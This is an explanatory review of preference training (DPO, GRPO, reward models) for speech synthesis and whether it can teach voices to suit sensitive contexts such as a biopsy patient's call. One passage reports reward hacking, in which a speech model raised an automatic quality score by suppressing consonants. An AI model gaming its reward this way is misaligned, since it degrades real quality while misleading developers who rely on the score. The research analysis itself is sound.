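# Preference optimization for generated speech, and whether it can teach a voice to suit its context

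## How speech models produce a voice and how preferences train them

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems turn text into speech, and spoken dialogue models answer a user's speech with speech. Both produce words together with a delivery, which covers prosody (pitch, loudness, timing and pausing), emotion and non-verbal sounds such as sighs. For example, a clinic's automated phone line might tell a patient awaiting biopsy results, "Your appointment is confirmed for Tuesday." The system can say the same words brightly, as it might to someone booking a dental cleaning, or in a slower, more subdued voice. The bright version may sound careless to this patient, while the subdued one could suggest bad news that the clinic does not have.

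Developers can adjust a speech model's delivery with preference pairs, which are two outputs for the same input, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. So far these pairs have mostly rewarded speech that is clear, sounds natural or matches a requested emotion. Can this kind of training also teach a model to choose a delivery that suits the listener, the situation and the conversation so far? If so, what comparisons would developers need for conversations in which the wrong tone can hurt, such as those about bereavement, diagnosis or crisis?

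### Speech tokens and the decoder

Speech tokens represent a recording, which is a continuous signal, as a sequence of discrete symbols that a language model can process. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. An encoder compresses the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and a quantizer replaces each vector with a code from a finite set, often the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A decoder then turns the codes back into sound. Acoustic tokens come from audio compression and are designed to preserve as much of the signal as possible, including the speaker's identity and background noise. Semantic tokens come from models that learn the structure of speech, and they emphasize its linguistic content.

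*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the whole chain. The system ranked first in July 2026 on a public leaderboard of blind listening comparisons. Its tokenizer reduces each slice of speech to ten numbers and rounds each number to one of three levels, which gives 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible tokens. Each second of speech takes 12.5 tokens, or one every 80 milliseconds, so the appointment line, which lasts roughly three seconds, takes about 38. A language model predicts these tokens one after another from the text and a sample of the target voice. A second network, a flow-matching model, starts from random noise and shapes it step by step into a map of the sound's energy over time and frequency. A vocoder then converts that map into a waveform. The flow-matching model and the vocoder together serve as the decoder.

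The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same text can therefore produce many different takes, some brighter and some flatter. Preference training depends on this variety because it works by making some takes more likely than others.

It also depends on whether the tokens carry the relevant differences. A choice among 59,049 codes takes 16 bits, or 200 bits per second of speech, while EnCodec, a neural audio codec in the survey by Guo and colleagues, uses up to 24,000. Researchers disagree about how much prosody survives in semantic tokens. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) altered only the pitch or loudness of recorded sentences, converted the results to tokens again and counted how many tokens changed. With some tokenizers,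 emphasizing a single word changed that word's tokens more than an equal change across the whole sentence did, especially for loudness. Building the codebook from emotional speech made the tokens more sensitive to prosody. The experiment did not test timing, which matters a good deal in making a voice sound subdued.

If the bright and subdued takes had identical tokens, preference training on the token-predicting model could not separate them. Developers have partly worked around this. According to *JoyVoice* (2025), a paper on a TTS system from the Chinese retailer JD.com, discrete tokens may lose fine prosodic detail, and the decoder cannot correct the language model when the two are trained separately, as they usually are. The system therefore passes the language model's internal vectors to the decoder and trains both together. Xiang and colleagues adopted the same design.

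### Cascades and end-to-end dialogue models

A system that answers phone calls has to process speech as well as produce it. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides such systems into two types. In a cascade, speech recognition transcribes the user, a language model writes a reply, and a TTS system reads it aloud. An end-to-end spoken dialogue model processes and generates speech representations directly, without text as the central intermediary.

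A basic cascade passes only text between components, so the user's emotion, prosody and speaking rate cannot influence the language model (*TASTE2*, 2026). If the patient's voice shakes as they ask about Tuesday, the recogniser's transcript leaves that out. The language model may still have access to the record of the biopsy in the patient's file, but the TTS component usually receives only the text of the reply, which reads like any routine confirmation.

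A developer can make this channel carry more information. Xiang and colleagues' system accepts free-form instructions about role, emotion, style and speaking rate, along with tags for local effects such as a laugh or a breath. Ji and colleagues describe a cascade whose language model writes style labels, such as "cheerful" or "fast", next to its reply to guide the TTS system. This requires the language model to decide on the delivery and describe it in words.

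End-to-end models can in principle respond to the voice itself. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a user says that a phone will not turn on, and both the words and the tone of the reply depend on how the user sounds. If the user sounds cheerful, the system guesses that a new phone is on the way and asks which kind; if the user sounds sad, it sympathises and brings up repairs.

Both designs are in use. Cascades remain widely deployed, according to *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026), because their components and the engineering around them are mature. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, offers a chained pipeline, a single speech-to-speech model, and GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time while a separate model handles the reasoning. The guide recommends the chained pipeline to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, as a clinic might, for example to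 run policy checks before any audio goes out. A single model can also perform worse than a cascade. On VoiceBench, a test of spoken questions, *AzeroS* (2026) reports 76.05 for a cascade and 72.91 for its own end-to-end model with a language model from the same family. On AIR-Bench, where tone and emotion matter, the cascades did poorly and the end-to-end models did better.

Access to the user's voice does not guarantee that a model uses it. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied four audio models using recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles. A simple classifier could identify the style from the internal state of each model's audio encoder with 82–85% accuracy, compared with 14% by chance. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, they were right for only 20%, 23% and 54% of clips. For sad speech, the figures were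 between 2% and 30%. One model labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the whispered and laughing versions. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) similarly concludes that the acoustic information is present but largely unused, and proposes training that targets it directly. Koduru and colleagues asked for a written description of the tone, so their result does not show whether the models' spoken replies would have changed with the tone.

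### From comparisons to a reward

Listeners often find it easier to pick the better of two takes than to record an ideal one or to score each take on a consistent scale. To learn from such choices, a developer needs a rule that connects them to some underlying quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as follows:

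$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here *x* is the input, *A* and *B* are two outputs, and *r* is a hidden reward, a number measuring how good an output is for that input. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers *A*. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged.

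What the model can learn about delivery depends on what *x* contains. If *x* contains only the text of the appointment line, half of the raters might imagine a dental cleaning and always choose the bright take, while the other half imagine the biopsy patient and always choose the subdued one. The votes would then split evenly, the best-fitting rewards would be equal, and the model would learn nothing about delivery. If *x* also included the caller's situation, the same votes would show a firm preference in each case.

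### Direct preference optimization

Given a reward, a developer wants the model to produce high-reward outputs without drifting far from what it learned earlier. The standard objective is therefore the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem:

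$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal trained probability π\* of an output is proportional to its reference probability π<sub>ref</sub> times exp(*r*/β). Dividing these products by their sum over all outputs, *Z*(*x*), makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model speaks the appointment line brightly 90% of the time and in a subdued voice 10% of the time, and the subdued take has a reward 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer the subdued take in only about 55% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, and its share goes from 10% to 45%. With β = 0.05, the share would be 86%. A small β can thus turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. The formula also implies that a delivery with zero probability under the reference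 model stays at zero, so the optimum only redistributes probability among takes the model could already produce.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at this optimum without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward through the two models' probabilities and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. The awkward term *Z*(*x*) is the same for both outputs and cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on preference pairs:

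$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- 𝓛<sub>DPO</sub> is the loss, the number that training reduces.
- 𝒟 is the dataset of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- *x* is the input, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred ("winning") output and *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected ("losing") one.
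- π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this training.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the whole output. For speech tokens, it is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens.
- *h*(*y*) is the log-ratio of an output, the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference.
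- β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference, σ is the logistic function, and log is the natural logarithm.

In an example pair with β = 0.1, the log-ratio of the chosen take is +2, so the model now makes it about 7.4 times as likely as the reference does. The log-ratio of the rejected take is −3, which makes it about one-twentieth as likely as under the reference. The margin is 2 − (−3) = 5, and β times the margin is 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.97. The update also gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

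The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give 0.47, although the model would then produce the preferred take less often than before. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in a TTS model with continuous tokens, where they replaced the log-ratios with differences in prediction error. The error was supposed to fall on winning samples and rise on losing ones, but it tended to rise on both, and they had to stop one of their two training runs early to protect speech quality.

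The word "preference" can mislead, because often no person has compared the two takes. In that run, Liu and colleagues generated 32 takes of each line and marked the one with the most pitch variation as preferred and the one with the least as rejected, which gave them 256,000 pairs. Listeners then judged the trained model more expressive than the original in 84.7% of comparisons. On naturalness, it lost 13.5% of comparisons, won 5% and tied the rest. A rule like this would probably favour the livelier take of the appointment line for every caller.

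*Breaking the Quality-Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking rule matters. Its model isolates one speaker from a mixture of voices. The researchers generated one set of candidates, ranked it by three different automatic measures, and trained a separate model with DPO on each ranking while keeping the decoding stage frozen. Before this training, a speech recogniser got 12.9% of the words wrong. Ranking by similarity to a clean recording, in the features of a pretrained speech model, reduced the errors to 12.3%, while ranking by the recogniser's errors left them almost unchanged at 13.0%. Ranking by an automatic score of perceived audio quality raised that score but also raised the errors to 16.9%, because the model had learned to suppress consonants that the scorer treated as distortion. This is reward hacking,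 in which the measured reward goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure. Further training made it worse, and at lower values of β the recogniser got more than 80% of the words wrong.

### Reward models and GRPO

A reward model gives an output a score that stands in for a rater's judgement. Developers can train one on the same preference pairs as DPO, adjusting it until the preferred output in each pair scores higher, with the loss −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>w</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>l</sub>*)). Basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score newly generated outputs that no rater has heard, so reinforcement learning can continue without new labels. The reward model's scores are reliable only for outputs similar to those in its training data, which is one reason for the KL penalty.

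Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for one input and compares their rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it. GRPO removes the second large network that an earlier method needed to estimate a baseline. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes the steps for a TTS model. The model generates a group of token sequences for one text, the decoder turns them into waveforms, and a reward model scores each waveform. The advantage of each waveform is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four waveforms with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update makes the tokens of above-average waveforms more likely and those of below-average waveforms less likely, with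 limits on step size and a KL penalty. GRPO needs only inputs and a scorer that can rate every new waveform, whereas DPO needs labelled pairs. *EmphTTS* (2026) presents this as a saving because preference datasets cost money to collect.

The saving is largest when an automatic measure can serve as the scorer. A speech recogniser can check whether the words are right, but *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding accurate content alone typically produces flat speech. In their GRPO stage, Xiang and colleagues combine four rewards, for correct content, plausible length, variety and the timing of pauses, and add a differentiable reward, which passes corrections to individual tokens. They compute all of these from the tokens before the decoder runs, which makes training faster but means the scores cannot reflect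 anything the decoder adds to the voice. None of the four rewards depends on who is listening. To train the appointment line for the biopsy patient, the scorer would need the patient's situation as an input, and if it learned from human comparisons, the cost of collecting them would return.

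## Training for clear and natural speech

In most speech research so far, the "preferred" take in a training pair is the one that a speech recogniser transcribed with fewer mistakes, or the one that came from a human recording. When people chose between takes, they usually picked the one that sounded more natural. "Preferred" therefore means quite different things across studies, and a model can learn only the qualities that determined which takes were preferred in its training pairs.

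### Recordings as the preferred side

In *SpeechAlign*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) set out to align a speech model with human preferences but considered it impractical to collect them at scale. Instead, they took 50,000 recorded sentences and their transcripts from LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings. For every sentence, they labelled the recording's tokens as the preferred output and the tokens the model generated from the transcript as the rejected one.

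The rule addressed a mismatch between training and use. The model's first stage predicts a coarse layer of tokens, and its second stage fills in seven finer layers. The second stage is trained on coarse tokens from real recordings, but in use it gets the first stage's predictions, which look different. A speech recogniser got 5.9% of the words wrong in speech rebuilt from real coarse tokens and 7.2% wrong in speech rebuilt from predicted ones. Training the first stage to favour tokens like the real ones should narrow that gap.

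The researchers used human listeners only to check the rule. The listeners heard 100 of the pairs, converted back to sound, and chose the better version in each for speech quality and similarity to the speaker's voice. The version from the recording won 71% of the time, tied 21% and lost 8%. The researchers then ran three rounds of DPO, adding new model outputs to the rejected side as they went. The word error rate fell from 7.2% to 6.0% on LibriSpeech and from 8.8% to 7.9% on a second corpus. Further training on recordings alone, with no rejected side, raised the rates to 8.0% and 9.8%, so the contrast between preferred and rejected versions seems to have mattered.

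The label in these pairs records whether a person or the model produced the tokens, so whatever delivery the audiobook reader used counts as preferred. If a reader had spoken the appointment line brightly, the bright version would have been labeled preferred, whether or not it suited a biopsy patient.

### Ranking takes by automatic measures

In *Preference Alignment Improves Language Model-Based TTS*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had their model produce ten takes of each sentence from the same three-second voice sample. They also found human preferences too expensive to collect, so they ranked the takes against one another by three automatic measures: a speech recogniser's word errors, similarity to the sample voice, and the output of UTMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a clip.

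The recogniser got 4.5% of words wrong on average, but the best take of each ten averaged 1.4% and the worst 13.5%. After DPO, the overall average fell to 3.0%, voice similarity rose from 0.635 to 0.667, and the predicted rating rose from 3.80 to 4.23. Human recordings scored lower than the trained model on both similarity and rating, at 0.625 and 4.08. This means that two clips of the same real speaker matched each other less closely than the model's speech matched the speaker it was imitating. Such scores are useful for catching bad takes, but once a model outscores the people it imitates, a further rise is weak evidence that it sounds more like a person.

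Later systems kept this approach. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025), in *Koel-TTS*, rank a multilingual model's outputs with speech-recognition and speaker-verification models, to reward speech that matches the text and the intended voice. *JoyVoice* uses a simpler rule. The model generates several takes of a text, and each take with no character errors is paired, as the preferred example, with each take that has at least one. If seven of ten takes have no errors, the rule yields 21 pairs.

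This works well for its purpose. In a version of the system with a separately trained decoder, reinforcement learning cut character errors on a Chinese test from 1.13% to 0.73%, a 35% reduction (the paper's text gives 48.4%, which does not match its reported error rates). Word errors on an English test fell from 1.75% to 1.45%. The recogniser makes more mistakes on human recordings from the same tests, 1.26% for Chinese and 2.14% for English, so clarity has little room to improve.

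The rule affects delivery only by accident, if at all. If the bright and subdued takes of the appointment line are both clear, the rule marks both as preferred and never compares them. If the subdued take slurs one syllable, the rule ranks it below every clean take, including the bright ones. DPO then lowers the probability of the whole subdued take, including its tone as well as its mistake. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (Kotoge and Sasaki, 2026) instead aims the feedback at particular tokens.

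*AlignDPO* (2026), a method for stopping TTS models from skipping, repeating or stalling, could similarly penalize slow speech. Its automated pipeline ranks takes partly by a "stretch ratio", the share of speech sounds that last at least twice as long as the average sound in the voice sample. A high ratio is a reasonable sign that the model has got stuck, but a deliberately slow reading in a voice copied from a brisk sample could also raise it.

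*REAL* (Song, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested how often listeners prefer the clearer of two clips, using pairs that people had already compared. The clip with fewer character errors was the listeners' choice in 18.75% of 400 ordinary pairs and 6.76% of 207 pairs from four strong recent systems. Random picks would agree about half the time, so the count presumably treats ties as misses. The average error rate in the second set was only 1.27%, so many of its pairs probably contain two error-free clips, and a rule based on errors cannot choose between them.

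### Flattened prosody in a Korean call-centre voice

DPO on pairs ranked by errors mostly does not reward delivery. Reinforcement learning on error rates can damage it. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) showed this in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, using a TTS model for a Korean call centre. They trained Llasa-1B, an openly available model, on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of real customer calls. They used the resulting model as the base for two kinds of further training.

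The first was GRPO, with a reward that combines two scores:

$$R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

*U<sub>c</sub>* falls from 1 towards 0 as the recogniser's character error rate rises. *U<sub>ℓ</sub>* falls in the same way as the average negative log-likelihood per token rises, so it is higher for more predictable output. Neither measures pitch or phrasing. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two, so a low score on either lowers it more than an ordinary weighted average would. For example, a take with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.66.

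After training on 1.6 million text prompts, the model made fewer errors than any other system in the study, but its pitch varied less than the base model's, and listeners ranked it last. When the researchers added a reward for sounding like the target speaker, similarity scores rose, but the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence, and the error rate reached 42.63%. Listeners still rated this version above the earlier one.

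The second kind of training was iterative DPO. In each of three rounds, the current model generated new takes, people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on 200 of the resulting pairs. Each round used the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference, so the training kept the model close to its previous version rather than to the original.

The researchers compared the results on 50 utterances from real calls. Twenty-seven people cast 596 blind votes between pairs of clips, which the researchers converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by wins and losses.

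| System | Character errors | Listener rating (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| Base model | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |
| Supertone (commercial) | 2.98% | 1046.9 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 (commercial) | 4.74% | 955.1 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts (commercial) | 2.91% | 848.9 |
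| GRPO on errors and likelihood | 2.20% | 753.7 |

GRPO clearly made the model's speech worse. On the conventional Elo scale, a gap of 396 points means that listeners would choose the base model over the GRPO model about 91% of the time. This is consistent with other researchers' reports that rewarding only accurate content produces flat speech.

The evidence for DPO is much weaker. Shin and colleagues conclude that 200 pairs a round consistently restore the prosodic variety listeners like. But the DPO rounds started from the base model, which had not lost its variety, and the published pitch distributions compare only the base model with the GRPO model. The paper describes the round 1 rating of 1096.5 as a rise, but it was higher only than the GRPO model's rating. Rounds 1 and 3 both rated below the base model, and all three rounds made more character errors than it did.

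Only round 2 scored higher than the starting model, by 40 points, which corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. The paper gives no margins of error. If the votes fell evenly across the nine rated systems, each system took part in about 132 comparisons, and chance alone would typically shift the gap between two systems by roughly 40 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same 27 people voted repeatedly on the same 50 sentences. Round 2 may be a real improvement, but these votes cannot establish it. They also give no reason to expect a model trained for one round or three to beat the starting model.

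The trouble with the speaker-similarity reward may come from how the researchers combined the rewards. *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also used GRPO with a speaker-similarity reward, but it standardised each reward within its group of takes before adding them up, and assigned credit for character errors to the part of the sentence where they occurred. Errors on a Chinese test fell from 1.70% to 1.37%, and similarity held steady. The study also included a reward for pauses, which checks whether the gaps between characters stay within set limits for ordinary and punctuated boundaries. This reward does address prosody, but it applies the same standard of pausing to every listener. Whether it prevents flattening is unknown, because the study compared the finished system's naturalness with a competitor's and not with that of the same system before GRPO.

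### Imitating better speech

If all of a model's own speech samples are somewhat flat or unclear, ranking them can only pick the best of a poor set. A developer might instead add better speech from another source and mark it as preferred, as Zhang and colleagues did with audiobook recordings. The same approach is attractive for sensitive conversations, where a skilled nurse could record the lines.

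Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, tested how well this works. They used two TTS models as students, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, and two sources of expert speech, human recordings and the output of a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS. The expert's version of each sentence was the preferred output and the student's own version the rejected one. They also compared DPO with other training losses, including Anchored Preference Optimization (in a variant called APO-zero) and Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA). If *u*<sup>+</sup> and *u*<sup>−</sup> stand for β times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs, the three losses are:

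$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO:}\quad & -\log\sigma(u^+ - u^-)\\
\text{APO-zero:}\quad & 1 - \sigma(u^+) + \sigma(u^-)\\
\text{NCA:}\quad & -\log\sigma(u^+) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u^+) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u^-)
\end{aligned}
$$

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between *u*<sup>+</sup> and *u*<sup>−</sup>, whereas APO-zero and NCA treat the two outputs separately. APO-zero's loss rises whenever the preferred output becomes less likely. NCA pulls *u*<sup>+</sup> towards log 2 (about 0.69) and pushes *u*<sup>−</sup> down.

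The difference between the losses became much larger when the researchers lowered β from 0.1 to 0.01. The table gives the results for CosyVoice with human recordings as the expert. The last column shows how the average log-probability of each token in the expert's speech changed during training.

| Loss | β | Word errors, LibriTTS test | Word errors, Seed-TTS test | Change for expert tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
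| Before training | – | 3.87% | 4.27% | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.348 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.473 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.083 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.056 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | +0.033 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | +0.061 |

The formula for DPO suggests why a small β is risky. With β at 0.01, the model needs ten times the margin between the log-ratios to reach the same loss as with β at 0.1, so it has to move much further from the speech it could already produce. In this experiment, the model trained at the lower setting also moved away from the expert's speech, and the typical expert token ended up with about 3% of its former probability. The speaker-extraction model described earlier also broke down at low values of β. Two settings in one student model do not show where the safe range lies, but a developer who lowers β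 to strengthen a slight preference about tone can expect similar problems.

Even at the safer setting, DPO on human recordings made CosyVoice less intelligible. Vu and colleagues point to earlier signs of the same problem. Tian and colleagues found that pairs ranked from the model's own outputs worked better than pairs with real recordings as the preferred examples. In *Koel-TTS*, Hussain and colleagues reported that speech degenerated when they preferred recordings under their default DPO settings. *SpeechAlign* did improve with recordings. The loss printed in that paper has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, and keeping the model so close to the reference model may partly explain the improvement.

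DPO worked better when the preferred samples were synthetic speech from Qwen3-TTS rather than human recordings. It cut CosyVoice's word error rate from 3.87% to 3.27% on one test and from 4.27% to 2.60% on the other. One possible reason is that CosyVoice learns from the preferred speech only after its own tokenizer has encoded it. Encoding removed most of the human recordings' advantage in clarity, while the synthetic speech kept most of its own. A nurse's recording would be encoded the same way, so it could lose clarity too, and the tokens might also drop some of its prosody.

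The study found that how closely a student learned the expert's speech did not always predict how well it spoke. CosyVoice improved with the synthetic expert even as the expert's tokens became less likely. GPT-SoVITS, trained with APO-zero on human recordings, made the expert's tokens more likely, but its word errors rose from 9.50% to 11.78% on one test and fell from 4.27% to 3.83% on the other.

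The researchers also tried a gentler approach, starting with targets that open with the expert's tokens and continue with the student's. For GPT-SoVITS with human recordings, this lowered the word error rate after DPO from 18.12% to 9.50%, the same as before DPO. For CosyVoice with the synthetic expert, it eliminated the gain on the first test. No setting of the method performed best in every case.

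All of these results come from automatic measures, not listeners. That matters because the study's quality predictor scored the original human recordings lower (4.07) than the untrained student (4.36). The study is good evidence about intelligibility, but it doesn't show whether a student that makes a few more word errors might still have learned something valuable from a human speaker's delivery.

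### What human raters compared

Human judgements could supply what these measures leave out, if raters hear enough to judge it. *VoiceStar* (2025), a paper on a TTS system, reproduces a typical set of rater instructions, written for evaluation and not for collecting training data. Raters heard two recordings and chose one of seven answers, from "A is much more natural" to "B is much more natural". The instructions told them to consider how likely it was that a human had recorded the speech, to listen for distortion, a metallic voice, mumbling and unclear phrases, and to judge each item independently. A receptionist might say the appointment line brightly or in a subdued voice, so a rater who followed these instructions could fairly call the two takes equally natural.

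*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of this kind, with 99,000 pairs from a range of advanced TTS models, in several languages and speaking styles. Human labels rate the pairs for intelligibility and naturalness. Neither label covers whether the speech suits the listener or the occasion. When Song and colleagues reused some of the pairs to test automatic judges, they gave each judge the sentence and the two clips but no information about who would hear them or why.

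Li and colleagues trained a reward model called VoiceJudge on a set of similar size, about 100,000 pairs with human annotations. It can compare clips on several dimensions, including naturalness and expressiveness. The main text of *M5-TTS* does not give the raters' instructions or mention any context they saw. It also gives no figure for how well the model agrees with people, reporting only that internal evaluations showed good agreement. To check consistency, the researchers tested the model on 311 pairs with the clips in both orders. It favoured their system 84.89% of the time in one order and 86.50% in the other, and it chose the same winner in both orders for 92.60% of the pairs. A consistent judge can still be wrong about tone, and *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examines the acoustic shortcuts that automatic speech judges take.

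The listening test in that audit also shows that preferences about speech quality are hard to interpret when clips differ in emotion. Fifteen listeners chose the clip with "better overall naturalness and speech quality", and some pairs compared a sad reading with a neutral one. The instruction gave no context for judging whether sadness was appropriate. A listener who preferred the neutral clip might have disliked the synthesis or just seen no reason for the speaker to be sad.

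Song and colleagues had raters judge delivery more closely. For their harder set, they asked ten people to weigh pronunciation, naturalness, human-likeness and expressiveness together, and kept only the pairs on which at least seven agreed. The texts came from six kinds of use, including customer service and news. The readings differed in whether pauses followed the meaning, whether the tone suited the text, and whether the delivery was too flat or too dramatic, among other things. The reward model trained on the *SpeechJudge* data matched the listeners on 83.00% of the ordinary pairs but only 58.45% of these, where guessing would give 50%. Labels that mostly separate good synthesis from bad seem to teach a model little about finer differences in delivery. Even these raters judged the tone against the text, though, and a bright voice suits the text of the appointment line, which is a plain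 confirmation.

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave their raters more information to judge by. Twenty native Japanese speakers who also understood English heard an English clip and two Japanese versions of it. They chose the better version overall, and compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts, with ties allowed. A randomly chosen rater agreed with the majority on the overall choice 85.8% of the time. The English clip sets the correct emotion, so raters need only judge which version comes closer to it. This suits translation, but for the biopsy patient there is no earlier performance to match, so a rater would have to know about the patient and work out what tone the line needs.

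## Training for a requested emotion

Emotional TTS usually has no original performance to match, so someone supplies a label such as "happy" or "sad" along with the text. Emotion accuracy measures how well the speech expresses that emotion. Unlike a count of recognition errors, it depends on delivery, so training on it can teach a model to distinguish the bright reading of the appointment line from the subdued one.

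Researchers sometimes ask listeners to pick the emotion they hear from a short list, or to rate how well the speech conveys an emotion. For training, they mostly use emotion labels and automatic classifiers, especially emotion2vec, which was trained on human speech. Several studies use the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), whose English part has ten speakers reading the same 350 sentences in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices.

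People often miss the intended emotion even in human recordings. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025), participants identified it in 70.8% of human clips, 62.0% of clips from the TTS model F5-TTS and 58.1% of those from CosyVoice2. A synthetic voice could exceed the human figure by exaggerating the emotion, without being a better voice.

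### Pairs, rankings and denoising steps

*Emo-DPO* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of DPO to this task. It paired recordings of the same sentence, with the one in the requested emotion preferred and one in another emotion rejected. For the appointment line, a request for "happy" would make the bright take the preferred one, and a request for "sad" would reverse the pair. Because the requested emotion is part of the input *x*, the two pairs do not cancel out the way votes from raters who imagined different patients would.

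Twenty listeners compared the trained model with CosyVoice, the model it started from, and chose the trained one 88.7% of the time. But the trained model had also received ordinary fine-tuning on ESD, and CosyVoice had not. When the researchers dropped the DPO loss and kept the rest of the training, similarity to the reference emotion stayed at 98.87 out of 100. Prosody similarity fell from 3.89 to 3.64, and the word error rate rose from 4.54% to 4.94%. Listeners did not hear that version, so it is unclear how much of the 88.7% came from the preference pairs.

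A pair can teach a model to sound sad rather than happy, but not how sad to sound. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-LiPO*, therefore used ranked lists, with three strengths for each emotion. For a request of "slightly sad", the list runs from slightly sad through moderately sad, extremely sad and neutral to a different emotion, such as happy. The five positions have preference scores ψ of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Training widens the gap in log-ratio between each take and every take below it, and weights the gap between positions *i* and *j* by

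$$\lambda_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \big|\log(1+i) - \log(1+j)\big|$$

The weight is about 0.94 when the requested take is paired with one in the wrong emotion, and about 0.10 when it is paired with one in the same emotion at the nearest strength. Training therefore penalizes confusing sad with happy roughly nine times as heavily as confusing slightly sad with moderately sad.

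The training speech came from another TTS model, GPT-4o mini TTS, which produced 45,500 clips. People checked the order of emotional strength only in the clips set aside for development and testing. Five annotators compared Emo-LiPO with a version of Emo-DPO trained on pairs of clips with different emotional strengths. They preferred Emo-LiPO in 58% of comparisons on control of strength, 78% on emotional expression and 89% on speech quality.

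If the request for the clinic's appointment line is "slightly sad", the ranking rule places an extremely sad take above a neutral one, although the neutral take would probably alarm the biopsy patient much less. The rule ranks takes by the distance between labels, without input from listeners.

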